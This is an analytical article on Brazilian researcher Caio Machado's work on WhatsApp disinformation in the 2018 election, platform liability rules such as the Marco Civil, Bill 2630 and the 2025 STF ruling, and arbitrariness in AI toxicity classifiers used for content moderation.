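# Caio Machado on AI, disinformation and elections in Brazil

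## Machado's background and his research on WhatsApp in the 2018 election

Caio Vieira Machado, who also publishes as Caio C. V. Machado, is a Brazilian lawyer and social scientist. He works on disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, and on the rules for internet platforms and artificial intelligence. His early research covers the October 2018 presidential election. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, won after a campaign that relied heavily on the messaging app WhatsApp.

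About 120 million Brazilians used WhatsApp in 2018, a tenth of its users worldwide. Most earlier research on political manipulation online had looked at Twitter and Facebook, where much of what people post is public. WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. Machado wanted to know how propaganda could reach a mass audience through a private messaging app, and how much of its spread was automated.

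Machado took a law degree at the University of São Paulo and then a master's in digital law at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. In 2018 he was studying for a second master's, in the social science of the internet, at Oxford. There he joined the Computational Propaganda Project, a group at the Oxford Internet Institute that studies how political actors use automation, algorithms and platform features to manipulate public opinion. He was also a Google policy fellow at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). He later co-founded and led Instituto Vero, a Brazilian digital-rights nonprofit, and completed two doctorates. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research institute, his Oxford doctorate was on scientific disinformation and health governance, and his São Paulo doctorate was on AI as "adjudicatory infrastructure". New America's *Caio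 Machado*, a profile from his time as a doctoral student, describes the Oxford project more narrowly, as research on anti-scientific disinformation in Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic. He has since audited language models with colleagues at Harvard, and he now works on AI incidents at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation.

### How WhatsApp carried political messages

Brazilian television channels must give parties free airtime during campaigns, and a party's share depends on its seats in Congress. In 2018 Geraldo Alckmin, a former governor of São Paulo backed by a large coalition, had about five and a half minutes, while Bolsonaro had eight seconds. Alckmin won less than 5% of the first-round vote, and Bolsonaro won the run-off with 55%. In *WhatsApp's Influence in the Brazilian Election*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Machado argued that Bolsonaro needed an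 effective digital strategy to make up for the missing airtime. A 2017 law had also severely limited campaign donations, so parties looked for cheap, scalable methods.

WhatsApp suited them because almost everyone with an internet connection had it. Text messages had long been expensive in Brazil, and many people went online only by phone, on plans with zero-rating, which let them use certain apps, often including WhatsApp, without using up their data allowance. Machado thought this pricing did political damage. Voters could receive and forward a doubtful claim for free, but searching the web to check it would use up their data, which he described as "effectively forcing them to pay to fact check". Brazil's net neutrality law did not clearly ban zero-rating.

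The argument is plausible, though Machado did not test it. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos examined messages that the public had sent to Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking project. Very few linked to the wider web, possibly because of zero-rating, but people may also prefer pictures and short texts. A proper test would compare voters on limited and unlimited data plans to see which of them looked claims up.

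Campaigns also needed telephone numbers. Congress had passed a data protection law in 2018, but the government had not yet set up a way to enforce it, and companies traded personal data freely. The BBC's *How WhatsApp is being abused in Brazil's elections* described software that scraped phone numbers from Facebook, sent their owners automated WhatsApp messages and added them to groups. The software benefited campaigners for various parties and candidates. A year later, a WhatsApp manager acknowledged that companies had used automated systems to send mass messages during the election, against the app's terms of use, The Rio Times reported.

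A WhatsApp group could then hold 256 people. Supporters posted invitation links on the open web, and anyone who clicked could join. A group's administrators could expel members, decide who could post, and add people who had not asked to join. Someone who posted a video in seventeen full groups could reach up to 4,352 people, or fewer where memberships overlapped, and each of them could forward it to friends and family. Supporters could thus use a conversation tool to broadcast. Machado said that nobody had anticipated this, and the rules of the time support his claim. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections, had banned the use of bots and fake profiles to boost campaign content but had paid little attention to WhatsApp.

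### Shared administrators and suspected bots

Machado's evidence for this account comes mainly from *Poder Computacional* ("Computational Power"), a 2018 ITS Rio study he wrote with the political scientist Marco Konopacki. They monitored 110 political groups from 17 to 23 October, between the two rounds of voting, and collected 26,487 messages. They also compared the groups' membership lists to see who belonged to several.

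The groups' memberships overlapped considerably. Fourteen pairs of groups shared at least 40 members, and the closest pair shared 58. Thirty-eight people belonged to ten or more groups. Some groups also shared administrators, and in one case the same four people ran seventeen groups supporting one candidate. Some of the groups claimed to represent different places yet seemed to circulate similar content, and Machado and Konopacki doubted that enthusiasts with shared interests could have produced such a pattern on their own.

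It is harder to say how far the pattern extended. Machado and Konopacki called isolated groups very rare, but only 55 of the 110 groups shared an administrator with another group in the sample, and the 223 pairs with more than ten members in common are under 4% of all possible pairs. Their way of finding groups would also have favoured connected ones, because they began with public lists and search engines, then added groups that members advertised inside those they were already watching. They found a dense core, but the groups outside it may have been quite ordinary.

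Machado's later summary for American readers was less exact than the study. He wrote that one user belonged to "over forty-nine political groups", but the highest figure in the study is 21. He also wrote that most groups contained one or two accounts with strong signs of automation, but he and Konopacki had found such accounts in only 33 of 110 groups. They had examined just ten accounts, so more groups could have contained them, but "most" goes beyond what they counted. The four administrators and their seventeen groups appear in both texts.

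The ten accounts were the most active in the sample. Together they sent 2,292 messages, about 229 each, against an average of roughly ten for users in general. To judge whether software was involved, Machado and Konopacki adapted a method from PegaBot, a Brazilian service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot. They looked at five things:

- whether the name, photograph and status seemed to belong to a person;
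- how many groups the account was active in;
- how often it posted;
- how far it repeated itself, and what type of content it sent;
- whether it reacted to other people and used emotional language.

Eight of the ten accounts showed no personal name, used impersonal pictures of a kind easily found online, and had a blank or default status. The ten mostly forwarded media, with little or no text of their own. They posted in bursts, with gaps of 1 to 20 seconds, and one account sent nine messages within ten seconds. Machado told the magazine IHU On-Line (Santos, 2018) that some accounts had posted every 10 to 20 seconds for long periods and had put identical content into several groups. Some used automation to advertise new groups for their candidate, or to encourage others to invade and spam his opponents' groups.

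From this he concluded that the accounts were probably either bots, which run entirely on software, or "cyborgs", people who use software to multiply their own activity. He told Santos that the method could not give complete certainty, which was practically impossible with the resources available to researchers. They could see what an account did but not the device or program behind it, so they could estimate the probability of automation only for an account as a whole, not for a particular message.

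Machado and Konopacki picked the accounts for their high output, so high output was bound to appear among the signs of automation. A person can also send nine messages in a few seconds by selecting nine pictures and forwarding them together, and a volunteer who fears harassment may well use a flag or a cartoon as a profile picture. The signs are more persuasive together than separately, but nobody had tested the method on WhatsApp accounts already known to be automated. Even if all ten accounts were bots, they sent less than 9% of the messages in the sample.

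A later study, *Bots, Ciborgues e WhatsAppers*, found a similar mixture among 1,040 members of Brazilian political groups in late 2020. Most were ordinary users, but a noticeable minority were bots and cyborgs that praised their group's favoured politicians or attacked rival politicians.

### Why Twitter looked so much cleaner

In the same months, Machado led an Oxford study of Twitter with a very different result. For *News and Political Information Consumption in Brazil*, Machado, Kira and colleagues (2018) collected 1.4 million tweets about the election from ten days in August. They classified the source of each link that users had shared at least five times. A source counted as "junk news" if it met three of five criteria: unprofessional standards, emotional style, poor credibility, strong bias, and imitation of real news outlets. Of 68,409 shared links, 1.2% led to junk news or to known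 Russian sources. About half led to professional news or to official political material, mostly from parties and candidates. The ratio of professional political content to junk was the highest in any election the project had studied.

Hashtags connected with Bolsonaro made up 45% of the traffic, but those for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Fernando Haddad, the successive candidates of the left-wing Workers' Party, had the largest share of tweets from very active accounts. Among users who followed known junk sources, Bolsonaro's supporters shared the widest range of such sources, while Lula's and Haddad's supporters shared the greatest volume.

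Machado compared the 1.2% with a much more alarming figure from WhatsApp, where only four of the fifty images that circulated most in political groups were real. The finding comes from fact-checkers at Agência Lupa, who used a monitoring system from the Federal University of Minas Gerais to follow 347 public groups up to the first round. The full breakdown, which Poynter (2018) published, is less stark than his summary: four images were completely true, eight were completely false, sixteen were real pictures out of context, and 22 fell somewhere in between. Both left and right had shared misleading images.

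The two figures measure different things. For Twitter, Machado and his co-authors counted links to publishers they judged to be junk, as a share of all the links they had classified. Lupa judged each of the fifty pictures that had spread furthest. A false photograph in a tweet would not have counted towards the 1.2%, and a misleading YouTube video would have counted only if the coders had classed its channel as junk. Machado's description of the figure as a share of "all Twitter content" is therefore too broad. The tweets also date from before 6 September, when a man stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally and conspiracy theories about the attack spread widely.

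WhatsApp may still have been the worse of the two for misinformation, a term that includes false claims made without intent to deceive. Daniel Avelar, a journalist who wrote his master's dissertation on the subject, analysed 11,957 viral messages from 296 political groups. He reported in Poynter (2019) that almost 39% contained claims that fact-checkers had found false and 3% contained verified facts. Professionals had not checked the remaining 58%. Messages with misinformation reached 43% more groups on average than verified ones.

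Machado thought that the people who made junk news had moved to places with less supervision because Twitter and Facebook had improved their monitoring and let users report false posts, and the authorities had signalled that they would act. Another explanation, given in the Twitter study, is that only a small and more politically literate part of the population used Twitter for news. Telling the two apart would require figures from before and after the platforms tightened their rules, but Machado had only a single snapshot of each service.

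Machado then studied the content of WhatsApp messages with a larger group, made up of Kira, Vidya Narayanan, Bence Kollanyi and Philip Howard, who directed the Oxford project. *A Study of Misinformation in WhatsApp groups* (Machado, Kira et al., 2019) used about 299,000 messages from 130 public groups in the period before both rounds of the election. The researchers sorted links by type of source, with junk news as one category. They devised a separate typology for a sample of 200 videos and images, because a forwarded image usually arrives without a publisher whose record a coder could examine. Researchers can use the two typologies to describe what circulated in these groups, but not how many people looked at it or what they thought of it.

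### From circulation to votes

Machado's post appeared under a headline that credited WhatsApp with helping Bolsonaro win. He and Konopacki had been more careful in ITS Rio's study, writing that they could not say whether automation and coordination had decided the success of any campaign, because political circumstances and social factors also strongly affect results.

The sample alone is too limited to support a stronger claim. Researchers could only enter groups whose links were public, and people who join an open political group are probably more partisan than the average voter. Most of the groups Machado and Konopacki found supported one candidate, and the two researchers warned readers not to compare campaigns on that basis. They could not see the private chats among relatives and colleagues, where an undecided voter might have met the same material. Machado thought it reasonable to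 assume that group members forwarded content to family and friends, and he had seen some of it in family groups himself, but he told Santos that he had no way to measure this.

Receiving a message also does not mean that it changed the recipient's vote. Machado cited a poll from between the two rounds in which 47% of respondents said they got news and information through WhatsApp, and 87% of those said they had received fake news there. By their own account, then, these respondents recognised at least some of the fake news they received. The polls also do not show how these voters would have voted without WhatsApp, and someone who joins a pro-Bolsonaro group has probably already decided.

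Machado told Santos that automation alone could not explain the result, and he gave much of the credit to Bolsonaro's supporters. He said Bolsonaro had spent years building a loyal following, whose volunteers did everything from spreading content to attacking opponents. The few operators broadcasting the material needed supporters who wanted it and would pass it on in their own names to people who trusted them.

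Research on later events looked more closely at those supporters. *Don't Talk to Strangers* (2025) surveyed a representative panel of Brazilian internet users twice. It linked lasting false beliefs about Covid-19 to support for then-President Bolsonaro, right-wing news sources and membership of WhatsApp groups with strangers. Surveys around the 2022 election, which Bolsonaro lost to Lula, found a similar pattern for false claims about the vote. Belief in those claims varied with political ideology, trust in the electoral process and democratic institutions, and how people got their information. People who took part in political groups on messaging apps were more likely to believe them. These findings don't establish whether the groups persuade people or whether people who already distrust the voting system seek out the groups.

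The 2022 findings fit an argument that disinformation is produced socially, not just passed down from leaders. On this view, a leader claims fraud and supporters supply the photographs, anecdotes and suspicions that make the claim feel true. Comprova's 2018 messages show something similar, and anyone with a phone could have made the typical one. Burgos described it as a real picture of electronic ballot boxes, taken out of context to allege fraud against Bolsonaro, with a short text that mixed real and invented misdeeds of the opposing party and urged people to share it.

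The case for organisation from above is still substantial. Companies sent bulk messages in 2018, and four people ran seventeen groups. But Machado's data show only who moved material between groups, not who made it or why others believed it. Organised networks and willing supporters probably needed each other, and the 2018 studies cannot show which contributed more.

### What Machado proposed in 2018

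His remedies followed from this mixed diagnosis. He told Santos that fewer people would believe conspiratorial content if they had learned to use the internet actively and critically. He also tied media literacy to zero-rating, since voters who have learned to check claims still can't do so on a phone plan that only covers WhatsApp. This link is the most distinctive part of his advice because it makes the price of data an election issue. He gave no evidence of how much either change would help.

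Machado wanted regulators to curb abuse of WhatsApp without dismantling a service that met an enormous demand, which meant neither blocking the app nor breaking its encryption. According to Poynter, Cristina Tardáguila, the director of Agência Lupa, and researchers at two Brazilian universities asked WhatsApp eleven days before the run-off to limit forwarding to five recipients, restrict broadcasts and cap the size of new groups. These proposals would have met his conditions, and none required anyone to read a message. With the forwarding limit, an administrator with seventeen groups would have needed four rounds of forwarding to reach them all. That would have been a minor inconvenience for an organised team, but it would have significantly slowed casual sharing. WhatsApp replied that there was too little time before the vote, but it later adopted tighter forwarding limits.

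Machado was warier of any technical fix that would let outsiders moderate messages, warning that it might weaken WhatsApp's encryption and start a dispute over the privacy of users' communications.

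## Platform liability and Machado's work at Instituto Vero

On a public social network, unlike in an encrypted chat, the company can read every post and delete it. Governments disagree about when the law should require the company to delete a post. This is a question of intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a platform or other online service for what its users post. In 2023, while he was director of Instituto Vero, Machado wrote a short article on the subject with Thaís Helena Aguiar, a lawyer and researcher there. *Emerging Regulations on Content Moderation and Misinformation Policies of Online Media Platforms* compares three older legal models and describes how governments were adding stricter duties to them.

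### One false post under three laws

Suppose someone posts a doctored photograph ten days before an election, with a caption accusing a named election official of loading fake votes into the machines, and the official wants the post removed.

In the United States she can sue the author, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops a court from treating the platform as the publisher, so the platform can ignore her complaint. It can also delete the photograph, because the same section protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even when the Constitution protects that material. The main exceptions concern federal crimes and copyright.

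Her complaint has legal weight under the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A platform is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but once it knows, it must remove the content promptly or risk liability. A false statement is not always illegal, so she would probably rely on her country's defamation law. The company then has to guess how a court would rule, and deleting the post is usually cheaper than defending it.

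Brazil took a third approach in its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. Under Article 19, as Congress wrote it, a platform became liable for a post only if a judge found the post unlawful and the platform disobeyed an order to remove it. For intimate images published without consent, a notice from the victim took the place of the court order.

Machado and Aguiar also noted that users in Brazil can sue a platform for wrongly removing their posts, because Brazilian law treats moderation as an act that can itself violate someone's rights. American law shields platforms from such suits. Article 19 does not spell out this remedy, and a user would also have to rely on the Marco Civil's guarantees of free expression and on ordinary contract or consumer law. Still, the possibility of a lawsuit gives platforms in Brazil some legal reason to hesitate before deleting posts.

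### From immunity to a duty of care

A duty of care requires platforms to act against harmful content without waiting for an order about each post. Germany moved in this direction in 2017 with its Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. Large social networks had to offer an easy way to report criminal content, check each report against criminal law, and remove plainly unlawful posts within 24 hours. Critics predicted that companies would delete too much. Machado and Aguiar cited an early study that found no such excess, but it came from the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist material online. It also remained uncertain whether the law prevented hate speech. Germany added an appeals procedure in 2021.

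The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates how platforms work more than it regulates individual posts. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, submit to independent audits every year, and offer at least one feed not based on profiling the user. A regulator looking into the doctored photograph would ask whether the platform's design helped such posts spread. Machado and Aguiar described this as an obligation to monitor harmful trends. They did not mention that the act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post, a safeguard that became important in the Brazilian argument.

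In their account, Britain's Online Safety Bill contained three duties: to protect all users from illegal content, to protect children, and, for the biggest services, to protect users from legal but harmful content. The third duty was the most likely to cover a false election post. The government dropped it for adults before the bill became law in October 2023.

Machado and Aguiar had two main worries about this trend. The first was that companies would have to make legal judgements about political speech, which they have no legitimacy to make. The second was that companies, unable to have people read everything, would use automated tools, which can suppress lawful speech in bulk.

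In a hypothetical example, 10,000 of a million election posts are illegal, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the lawful posts. The filter would remove 9,500 illegal posts and 19,800 lawful ones. If the law punishes the company for the 500 illegal posts it missed but not for the 19,800 lawful posts it removed, the company has little reason to loosen the filter.

They were also concerned that not every company can afford the software and staff to moderate quickly. But they did not oppose regulation, and wrote that "new means of limiting and removing content are now necessary" to sustain freedom of expression and balance it with other rights. They concluded with a warning about chilled speech, and proposed no test for telling a reasonable duty from an excessive one.

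### The fight over Bill 2630

Brazil's own attempt was Bill 2630 of 2020, widely called the Fake News Bill. It started as a measure against disinformation and grew into a general law on platforms. Machado and Aguiar saw users' rights and transparency as its core. Platforms would have to publish general statistics, analyse the risks of their services and algorithms, and explain to individual users why they had moderated a post. They noted that parts of the bill were still controversial, but did not recommend that Congress pass or reject it.

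They said little about the bill's own duty of care, its most disputed part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, examined it closely. Amendments in 2023 added Article 11, which required platforms to work diligently against illegal content and referred to about 40 crimes in six laws. One was the failure of a doctor or nurse to identify a newborn correctly, which has no obvious connection with social media. Others, such as crimes against the democratic state, have exceptions for political protest that even judges find hard to apply. EFF pointed out that Instagram had already censored images of a deadly 2021 police raid in Jacarezinho, a poor neighbourhood of Rio de Janeiro.

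EFF also objected that the bill encouraged general monitoring. A platform cannot easily show that it looked diligently for 40 kinds of crime unless it checks everything, and the bill, unlike the EU's act, did not say that platforms have no duty to do so. EFF preferred duties about process, which the bill also contained. These require a company to assess how its service affects human rights and to reduce the harm.

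The first argument for a duty of care is that Article 19 is weak. A court order can arrive after the vote, and it covers one post while copies continue to circulate. Meanwhile, the platform may be recommending the post or taking money to advertise it, which weakens its claim to be a neutral carrier. Article 11 also provided that regulators would not judge platforms on isolated cases, which addresses part of EFF's complaint. The list of crimes was still a poor way to define the duty. A shorter list, with an express ban on general monitoring, would have kept most of the benefit.

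The Chamber of Deputies approved urgent treatment for the bill in April 2023, but its speaker, Arthur Lira, took it off the agenda on 2 May. According to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), Google had hired former president Michel Temer to help block the bill and linked to a post against it from its homepage, while Meta had bought full-page newspaper advertisements and space in the capital's airport. The bill's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, still hoped for a vote after the summer recess, Congresso em Foco reported, but in April 2024 Lira abandoned the text and promised a working group instead. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) attributes the bill's failure to the companies' lobbying, but religious and right-wing politicians also helped defeat it by campaigning against what they called a censorship bill.

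### Machado in Congress and Vero's funders

Machado took part in public hearings in Congress on Bill 2630, on the reform of the electoral code, and on the reform of the National Security Law. Congress repealed that law, which dated from the military dictatorship, in 2021. He disclosed his participation in *Caio Vieira Machado*, a profile for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body. He listed the subjects of the hearings but not his arguments, so his article with Aguiar is the better guide to his views on the bill.

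In the same profile he named the organisations that had supported Vero over the previous five years: Open Society Foundation, Mozilla Foundation, the Brazilian science funder Serrapilheira, the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), Google, Meta and TikTok.

Three of these funders run platforms whose liability Machado was writing about, and two of them fought Bill 2630. He and Aguiar declared no competing interests and no funding for the article. If Vero, where both worked, had already received the platform grants, they would have been worth mentioning. There is no sign that the money shaped the argument. The article's caution about liability suits the platforms, but free-speech groups such as EFF were more critical of the bill than Machado was.

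### The charge of a censorship network

Vero's critics have made a different accusation. In early 2024 the journalist David Agape, in *The Rise of the Censorship Industrial Complex in Brazil*, described a network of courts, nonprofits, universities and technology companies that suppressed conservative speech. Agape told Brazil's Senate that he had worked with the American writer Michael Shellenberger on the Twitter Files, an investigation of attempts to control online speech. Vero was founded with the YouTuber Felipe Neto, who has more than 46 million subscribers, according to *Felipe Neto*, an ISOJ conference biography. Neto backed Lula in 2022 and supports platform regulation.

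He wrote that in 2020 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, trained staff of the electoral court (TSE) to identify disinformation, and that Vero sponsored both the training and TSE events against disinformation. He did not name Machado or print a reply from Vero.

The court's records support part of this. *Parceiros do Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação* (2023), the TSE's list of partners in its programme against disinformation, shows DFRLab as a member from 21 October 2020 and Vero from 23 September 2021. Vero was not yet a partner when the training took place, though it could have sponsored a course without being one. The TSE was open about the arrangement. *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação*, its plan for 2022, describes the programme as a network with the court as its hub.

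The 162 partners included Lula's Workers' Party and Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, so the list is poor evidence of a conspiracy against one side. But the partners had different roles, and some monitored social media for the court. TSE's report on the 2022 election, *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação no âmbito da Justiça Eleitoral* (2023), names eleven of these monitors. Vero is not among them, but the eleven were only examples, and a partner could do both training and monitoring. TSE's *Termo de Cooperação* with the Tide Setubal foundation, which joined a day after Vero, covered both.

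Neither teaching officials to trace a false story nor monitoring public posts is censorship. Comprova, the fact-checking project, examined a related claim that the TSE had outsourced censorship to private contractors. It found nothing in the terms of two monitoring and press-clipping tenders that let contractors take posts down, according to Crusoé's *Monitoramento de redes sociais e de notícias pelo TSE*. Agape counts Comprova as part of the network, but the tenders are public, so anyone can check this finding against their terms.

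His argument about the court's own power is stronger. In June 2022 the TSE opened a system for anyone to report false claims about the election. By March 2023 it had received 43,559 reports and forwarded 26,285 of them to the platforms through a privileged channel. That is about 60%, though the TSE reports 68%. A company will find it hard to ignore a notice from the court that runs the election, even when no judge has ruled on the post. This is a version of Machado and Aguiar's first worry, in which a public authority prompts the company's decision.

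### Removal within hours

The TSE went further on 20 October 2022, ten days before the run-off between Lula and Bolsonaro. Resolution 23.714 banned false or seriously decontextualised claims that damaged the integrity of the election, including the voting and the count. Platforms had to remove such posts within two hours of a court order. The limit was one hour between two days before the vote and three days after it. The fine for each further hour was between 100,000 and 150,000 reais.

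Article 19 had worked poorly against copies, and the resolution addressed this. After the full court ruled on a piece of disinformation, its president could extend the decision to other posts with identical content by listing their addresses in an order, without a new case for each. If the court had ruled against the photograph of the election official, its president could have ordered the removal of a hundred reposts in an afternoon. The court could also suspend accounts that repeatedly produced disinformation and block a platform that kept disobeying its orders.

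Peduzzi (2022) reported that the judges approved the resolution unanimously. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, justified it by citing a 1,671% rise since 2020 in reports of disinformation sent to platforms. That figure may exaggerate the change, because in 2020 the court's reporting channel accepted only complaints about bulk messaging. The court's daily figures for 2022 are better evidence of a rise, and they show that the number of reports roughly doubled between the two rounds of the election.

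Under this resolution, a court rather than a company decided what was unlawful, which addressed the first of Machado and Aguiar's worries. But the same court wrote and applied the rule, and it could act against copies without anyone asking. The deadlines left platforms no real time to object. Brazil's prosecutor general challenged the resolution as censorship and as an invasion of Congress's powers, but the Supreme Federal Court (STF) let it stand. The rule remained after the emergency had ended, and Instituto Atuação (2024) included it in an annotated collection of digital election rules for that year's municipal vote.

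### The Supreme Court rewrites Article 19

With Bill 2630 dead, the STF did much of what Congress had not. On 26 June 2025 it ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, liability depends on the type of content and how it spreads:

- For most unlawful content, a platform can be liable if it ignores a notice from the person affected.
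- For crimes against honour, such as defamation, it is still liable only if it disobeys a court order, though it may remove the post earlier.
- For paid advertisements and content spread by networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable unless it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
- For the mass circulation of especially serious content, including terrorism, child sexual abuse material and certain crimes against democracy, it has a duty of care.

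The duty of care resembles the one in Bill 2630 but covers fewer crimes. A platform breaches it only if it systemically fails to prevent or remove the listed content, so one missed post is not enough. This is closer to the approach EFF preferred, but companies must still search for that content, so the worry about general monitoring remains.

In the case of the doctored photograph, the official would still need a court order because her complaint is about defamation. If the author had paid to promote it, the platform would be presumed liable. Once a court had found the photograph unlawful, platforms would have to remove identical copies if anyone notified them.

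The ruling also weakened the protection for people who post, which Machado and Aguiar had singled out. Someone whose post a platform removes under the duty of care can ask a judge to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation even if the judge agrees. A platform can now lose much more money by leaving an illegal post up than by deleting a lawful one. However, the STF did require platforms to give users a fair procedure and publish yearly transparency reports, which may expose some mistakes.

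The old Article 19 still applies to private messages, but only for interpersonal communication. The STF did not settle whether that includes large political groups with public invitation links, like those Machado studied in 2018.

The ruling left the special rules for elections in place. In 2024, the TSE had already adopted a duty of care that required platforms to reduce the circulation of plainly false claims about the voting process and made them liable if they did not immediately remove certain dangerous content during a campaign. The 2026 general election was the first since the STF's decision, and the TSE issued Resolution 23.755 for it. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) found important advances and problematic points in the new rules. A false post about the 2026 vote could therefore fall under the TSE's campaign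 rules as well as the STF's general ones. A platform with hours to find every copy of the post would need software to do it.

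## What happens when AI models moderate speech

Such software is usually a classifier, a model that reads a post and returns a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers judge a classifier by its average accuracy on posts that people have already labelled. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can give opposite labels to the same post, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Machado studied this problem as a research fellow at Harvard, with Juan Felipe Gomez, Lucas Monteiro Paes and Flavio Calmon. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), they measured how often it happens and argued that it violates human rights.

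### Forty versions of one classifier

The team first compared eight popular toxicity classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The most accurate was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. The team repeated this training 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose training error was close enough to the original's.

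To check that the result was not peculiar to one model, they did the same with the second-best classifier, which had learned from online comments in a collection called Jigsaw. This time they trained 20 versions and kept 16. They then ran all the versions on four English test collections and calculated two measures:

- Arbitrariness = posts on which at least two versions conflict ÷ all posts
- Pairwise disagreement on one post = ordered pairs of versions that conflict ÷ M(M − 1), where M is the number of versions

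If 5 of the 35 versions flag a post and 30 do not, 5 × 30 = 150 of the 595 possible pairs of versions conflict, so pairwise disagreement on this post is about 25%. For arbitrariness, the post counts as one conflict, the same as a post that splits the versions 17 to 18. The table gives the overall results, with pairwise disagreement averaged over all posts.

| | ToxiGen classifier | Jigsaw classifier |
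|---|---|---|
| Versions trained | 40 | 20 |
| Versions kept | 35 | 16 |
| Arbitrariness | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The first measure, arbitrariness, depends on how many versions the researchers train. Adding a version can raise it but never lower it, so part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may come from comparing 35 versions with 16. Pairwise disagreement does not have this problem. By that measure, a company that replaced one ToxiGen version with another would change about one decision in twelve.

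The test collections were also harder to classify than ordinary posts. Their creators filled two of them with implicit insults without slurs or swearwords, and built a third, DynaHate, to fool classifiers. A platform where most posts are plainly harmless would probably see fewer conflicts.

The rate of conflicts varied by subject. In the ToxiGen experiment, the verdict depended on the seed for 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements against women or men. The gaps were wider in the Jigsaw experiment, where verdicts on racist statements were more than twice as arbitrary as those on statements against women or men. An earlier passage gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for statements against women or men, without naming the classifier. The later figures are safer to cite because the earlier ones don't match the ToxiGen results and fall just short of the "more than twice"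 reported for Jigsaw.

The researchers also asked whether the classifiers conflicted only where people did, using two collections in which several people had labelled the same comment. Conflicts were more common on comments that had divided the annotators, even though the classifiers had no information about those divisions. But the classifiers also conflicted on many comments that the annotators had judged unanimously. One collection includes comments with a single annotator, which count as unanimous, so some of these comments may have been less clear than they looked.

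### The judge who flips coins

Gomez and colleagues compared the classifiers to judges who are all right equally often. In 34% of cases, at least two of the judges would rule differently, only because of chance. The researchers likened this to a judge flipping a coin to decide whether a post stays up.

Their legal standard was the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Its Article 19, which is unrelated to Article 19 of the Marco Civil, allows restrictions on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a legitimate aim. The researchers saw a violation of free expression because a random seed is not a legal reason to restrict speech. They saw discrimination in the uneven rates because protection from abuse depends more on luck for some groups than for others. They also saw a violation of procedural justice, because nobody can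 tell from a single classifier which of its decisions would have changed with another seed, so a user cannot challenge a decision on that ground. In their view, the violation exists even when the classifier reaches the legally correct result.

The researchers acknowledged that the treaty binds states, not companies, but replied that platform laws and the United Nations' principles for business extend similar duties to companies. The state's role is clearer when a court orders the removal, and their main Brazilian example was the electoral court's 2022 resolution. They feared that platforms, with only hours to act, would use more models to find posts "similar" to one the court had banned. However, the resolution covered only identical content, and software can find exact copies by matching digital fingerprints, without a trained model. The researchers' concern does apply to altered copies,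 such as a cropped screenshot or a video with a new caption, because these are harder to match.

The coin comparison exaggerates how evenly the ToxiGen versions split. On a typical disputed post, about 86% of them gave one answer and 14% the other. Chance also plays a part only during training, so a deployed classifier gives the same text the same verdict every time.

Chance alone doesn't make a decision unlawful. Brazilian courts, like many others, assign cases to judges by lot, and two judges may well rule differently. People accept this because judges have to give reasons and the losing side can appeal. A company could remove the randomness by always using the same random seed, but its users would be no better off. The experiment is better understood as evidence about the reasons for a decision. If a different seed would have reversed the decision, the platform can't honestly say that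 its rules required that result. This is a procedural fault even when the result is correct, though it does little harm to someone whose lawful post stayed online. In such cases it makes more sense to audit the system than to compensate each user.

The discrimination claim is weaker than the procedural one. Gomez and colleagues treated any difference between groups as a violation, even one with a clear explanation, but some subjects may attract more ambiguous language. The test collections also record whom a statement is about, not who wrote it, so the results are weak evidence of whether LGBTQ users lose more of their own posts.

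Errors that all versions share may matter more than the conflicts between them, because a user whose post is wrongly removed is treated unfairly even if every version agrees. The original ToxiGen classifier was right on only 58.1% of DynaHate sentences. If the retrained versions were about as accurate, any two of them would have made the same mistake on roughly 38% of the sentences, while conflicting on 8.4%.

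### Voting, human review and Portuguese

Majority voting would make decisions more stable by removing much of the luck. If each version has a one-in-seven chance of giving the less common answer on a disputed post, a majority of five independently trained versions gives that answer only about 2% of the time. Posts that split the versions almost evenly would remain uncertain, and voting would not correct the errors the versions share or supply a reason for the decision.

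Gomez and colleagues asked companies to disclose and reduce arbitrary decisions, and to use more human review for some subjects and types of speech. They did not want platforms to stop using automated moderation. They acknowledged that their experiment tested only a choice between toxic and not toxic, while real systems may grade severity, apply several categories at once, or reduce a post's reach instead of deleting it.

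Good evidence supports combining software with human reviewers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from 21 September 2022. No classifier could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But the classifiers ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Reviewers who start with the highest-scoring posts can therefore catch a lot of hate speech while checking only a small share of posts.

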